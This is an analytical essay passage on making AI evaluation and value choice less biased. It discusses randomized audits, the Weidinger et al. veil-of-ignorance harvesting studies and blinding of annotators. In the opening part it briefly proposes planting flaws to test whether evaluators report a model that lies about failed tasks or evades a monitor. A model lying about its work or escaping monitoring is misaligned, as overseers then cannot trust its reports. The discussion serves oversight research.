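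Researchers could test for bias by giving several evaluation teams the same model and the same internal records. They would randomly assign some teams to work for the developer, with the prospect of another contract, and the rest to work for a central fund. If the developer's teams consistently reported less risk, the difference would measure the effect of working for the developer.

The organizers could also plant a known flaw in the model and see which teams reported it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether a monitor reports it. A team might miss the flaw through lack of skill rather than leniency, but with enough teams, random assignment would spread skill about evenly between the two groups.

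Such a test would work best for specific claims, such as whether a model lies about failed tasks or whether a monitor catches it. It would be harder to apply to an overall judgment that catastrophic risk is low, because nobody can remeasure that risk the way the colleges remeasured pollution.

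## Choosing rules for an AI from behind a veil of ignorance

Central payment and repeat measurements weaken an auditor's reasons to favor a client. A veil of ignorance instead lets people keep their stake but makes them choose before they know which option will serve it. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, compare this to having a friend cut a birthday cake without knowing which slice they will get.

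John Rawls used the veil to ask which principles of justice people would accept if they did not know their own class, health, talents or wealth. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, he thought they would choose equal basic rights for everyone and allow inequality only if there was equal opportunity and the inequality most benefited the least advantaged. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximize the overall return. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that someone who has an equal chance of being anybody and wants the best expected result will reason as a utilitarian. Hiding people's positions therefore does not automatically favor the worst-off. Philosophers still dispute the assumption of equal chances, and Weithman rejects it in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*.

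### The harvesting game

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people choose a rule for an AI in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analyzed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. Participants earned a bonus for each tree harvested from their own field.

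An AI assistant also collected trees, and the participant chose one of two rules for it. The first was to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields. The second was to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. A control group chose after learning which field they had, and the others chose before.

The invented harvests below show why Rawls and Harsanyi disagree.

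| AI's rule | Sparsest field | Second sparsest | Second densest | Densest field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 6 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| Help the worst-off | 12 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 17.5 |
| Maximize the harvest | 6 | 10 | 32 | 40 | 22 |

Rawls's reasoning favors the rule that helps the worst-off, because the smallest harvest under it is 12 trees instead of 6. A person with an equal chance of getting each field would expect more trees from the maximizing rule. But Harsanyi's theory is about how much people value an outcome, and a cautious person may value the first few trees most. Even a purely selfish person who valued every doubling of the harvest equally would slightly prefer the rule that helps the worst-off.

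In four of the five studies, people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off significantly more often than the control group did. The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the result was more likely behind the veil.

| Study | What was different | People analyzed | Choosing to help the worst-off | Repeating a choice despite a selfish reason to switch |
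|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3 | Participants played the game in real time | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No significant difference |
| 5 | Neutral names for the two rules | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

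If half of the control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of the people behind the veil did so. A ratio of 9.3 would mean 90%, but that estimate comes from a small study and is very imprecise. The estimates from the two large, preregistered studies are more reliable.

The effect is large enough to matter in training. If a developer trained one model on choices made behind the veil and another on the control group's choices, with λ at 0.1, an odds ratio of 2.6 between the two groups of raters would grow to about 14,000 between the two models.

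### When the rule no longer paid

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose for another round. Some people had a selfish reason to switch, because the rule they first chose had helped them in their old field but would not in the new one.

In study 2, some people chose the rule of helping the worst-off, benefited from it, and then moved to a dense field. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30% of the control group. The veil had no such effect on people who had chosen the maximizing rule and then moved to a sparse field, where 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it.

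Weidinger and colleagues interpret this as support for Rawls's view that people continue to endorse what they chose behind the veil. But the veil may also have changed who chose the rule of helping the worst-off. Someone in the control group with a sparse field could choose that rule just for the money, and would have no reason to keep it after moving to a dense field. Behind the veil, nobody could know that they would earn more under the rule, so the people who chose it probably included fewer opportunists. The 36-point gap could therefore appear even if the veil changed nobody's principles.

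Filtering out opportunistic choices would still be useful to a developer. The result is weaker evidence that people will stand by a rule when it disadvantages them. The second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping the rule, and about a third of the veil group still dropped it. The sample was also small, since only 96 people in study 2's veil group had a reason to switch.

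### Fairness or caution

People behind the veil might help the worst-off because they think it is fair, or because they fear getting the sparsest field themselves. To separate these motives, the researchers asked participants to explain their choice and fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes to risk. Two people who did not know which group a participant was in marked whether each explanation mentioned fairness or equality.

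Mentions of fairness predicted choices behind the veil much better than attitudes to risk did. By the researchers' measure, fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices in study 1, risk attitudes for 6.5%, and political orientation for no more than 2.5%. People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group in every study except study 4, where the difference was not quite significant.

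This comparison is biased toward fairness because participants explained their choice after making it. Someone who has just told an AI to help disadvantaged players will naturally describe the decision as fair, whatever the original motive. The risk questionnaire had no such connection to the choice. Some explanations also fit both motives. One participant wrote that, without knowing which field they would get, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

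Study 4 complicates the fairness explanation further, because the veil still made participants more likely to help the worst-off even though they knew the other three players were bots. Caution can explain this result, but concern for other people cannot, since no other person could benefit from the AI's help. However, participants may have applied a habit of fairness without asking whether bots deserve it, and mentions of fairness still predicted their choices better than risk attitudes did.

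The other players were bots in all five studies, but the researchers told participants otherwise in every study except study 4. The deception matters only if participants saw through it, which would make those studies more like study 4.

A better way to separate caution from fairness is to compare choices that affect only the chooser with choices that also affect others. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch that did this. People behind the veil gave the worst-off more priority when other people's money was also at stake. Caution would be the same in both cases, so the difference is stronger evidence that fairness plays a part.

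### The wording and the choice of rules

In study 5, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the harvests only as bar charts. The veil no longer had a significant effect on choices (p = 0.21). The researchers conclude that people need a description in words to prompt moral reasoning.

People may also have taken the word "disadvantaged" as a hint about the right answer, especially behind the veil, where they had little else to guide them because they didn't know their field and so couldn't easily follow their own interest. Labels also made a large difference in the die-roll experiments.

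However, study 5 was small enough that, judging by the precision of study 2, it would miss an effect as large as study 2's about half the time. Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often than the control group did, even with the neutral labels. The wording may therefore have removed the effect, or the study may have failed to detect it. Gabriel and McKee, who worked on the studies, wrote that people behind the veil preferred to help the disadvantaged across all five versions, which makes the evidence sound more consistent than it was.

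Offering only two rules may have exaggerated support for helping the worst-off. An older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered four rules. Groups of five students had to agree on a rule for distributing income before a random draw gave each of them an income class. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in detail.

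| Rule | Groups that chose it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest income | 1 |
| Maximize the average income | 1 |
| Maximize the average, with a guaranteed minimum | 23 |
| Maximize the average, with a limit on inequality | 2 |
| No agreement | 7 |

The two rules most like those in the harvesting game were each chosen by one group. The students discussed their choice and had to agree unanimously, which may have encouraged compromise. Even so, the result suggests that many of Weidinger and colleagues' participants would have preferred an AI that guaranteed everyone a minimum harvest and then collected as many trees as possible. The researchers recommend testing such mixed rules.

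In Nautilus, they described the work as a proof of concept. Later research bears on it only indirectly. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reviews experiments in which people decide before or after learning their role. Several found a difference, while others found mixed results or none. Where there was a difference, people tended to be more considerate of others before they knew their role. The paper's own experiment found the same.

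### Helping the worst-off is not the same as being unbiased

Gabriel and McKee report that people who knew which field was theirs tended to choose the rule that benefited them. The veil prevents this almost by definition, so the studies' main result is about which rule people choose when they cannot favor themselves.

An impartial person could choose either rule. In the self-driving car experiments, reasoning behind a veil made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save more people, which is closer to Harsanyi's prediction. In the harvesting game, it made them more willing to accept a smaller total harvest to help the worst-off. A developer who uses the veil therefore cannot assume that it will change an AI's behavior in a particular direction.

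Using choices made behind the veil as a standard of impartiality can also hide bias. If most people behind the veil choose to help the worst-off, a person with a sparse field who makes the same choice out of self-interest will look impartial.

### Rating without knowing one's side

Many institutions already hide information from the people who make judgments. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) describe orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen and journals that conceal authors' names from reviewers. They connect these practices to deliberate ignorance, the choice not to seek available information. After German reunification, for example, some East Germans declined to read their secret police files because they did not want to turn against whoever had informed on them.

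When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the developer could give an outside annotator a neutral account of what the two people did, without revealing which of them asked. This would make it harder for the annotator to favor the user just for being the user.

The annotator would eventually need to know who the user was, though, because an answer should also be useful to the person who asked. Hertwig and colleagues note that US courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision about guilt but consider it in sentencing. Annotators could likewise judge who was at fault before learning who the user was, and then rate how helpful the answer is.

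When raters have money at stake, a draw held after the judgment could assign their roles, like the coin flip suggested earlier for the used-car advertisements. A purely selfish annotator who expected to be paid as either a seller or a buyer would consider

expected gain from hiding the fault = p × seller's gain − (1 − p) × buyer's loss

where p is the chance of being paid as a seller. If hiding the gearbox fault gains the seller $600 and costs the buyer $1,000, an even chance of each role gives an expected loss of $200, so even a selfish annotator should prefer to disclose it. If the developer instead set p at 90%, because most of the assistant's users are sellers, the annotator would expect to gain $440 from hiding it. The odds have to reflect everyone the advertisement affects, and each sale has one buyer and one seller.

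Assigning roles only after raters have submitted their ratings would discourage strategic misreporting as well as self-serving bias, because raters who do not know which side they will be on have no reason to lie for either. But roles have to be redrawn for every batch, or raters will know theirs from the second batch onward. The draw also protects only the people whose positions it includes. For example, a draw between the buyer and seller of a car does not protect other drivers whom a failing gearbox could endanger.

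A third design asks people to choose rules instead of judging cases. Annotators might decide, before learning their role, whether an assistant should always disclose known faults when it writes advertisements. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. Developers can apply such rules by writing them down and training a model to criticize and revise its own answers according to them. Neuman describes this method as an attempt to rely less on case-by-case labeling.

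People can still favor themselves when they apply a rule. A seller who agreed to disclose "known faults" may decide that an occasional grinding noise is not a fault. The developer would need people who have no stake, or who do not know which side they are on, to settle such cases too.

### What raters already know

The players in the harvesting game had no history with their fields, but real users know who they are. Neuman argues that a wealthy person behind a veil still has a lifetime of experience of being wealthy. The ventilator study found that imagining another position can still help people who know their own, but its participants were judging a case between strangers. Nobody has shown that the exercise would work as well on a user who is angry with their sister and wants to hear that she was wrong.

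Other details can reveal what a developer tries to hide. Hertwig and colleagues describe a program that selected patients for extra care without data on their race. The program used past medical costs to estimate need. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the program underestimated their needs. Similarly, an account of a quarrel might reveal which person wrote it if it explains only one person's motives.

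Hiding information can even harm the people it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk assessment that ignores gender tends to overestimate their risk. Raters can also lose useful knowledge when they set aside their identities. Neuman cites critics of Rawls who warn that telling people to forget their race may also mean telling them to forget what racism does. A car seller asked to set aside a seller's point of view might ignore what they know about which faults matter.

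Since people cannot forget who they are, a developer might hand the choice to an AI model, which has no class, gender or childhood. Neuman raises this possibility but cautions that a model's apparent impartiality may come from the dominant views in its training text or from what its developer rewarded. Deck and colleagues offer some evidence of this problem. They repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents, and in the main version 29 of 33 groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. The choice of rule also varied with the models used, as 14 of 33 groups of Chinese models chose to maximize the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 groups of American models.

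A developer cannot hide everything that gives annotators a stake in their judgments. Annotators know how much work a comparison takes, so a veil does not stop them from choosing whichever answer is quicker to check. They also know that a client is paying for their work. A vendor could conceal the client's name and which answer came from the client's model, but annotators who want more work would still have a reason to guess what the client wants.
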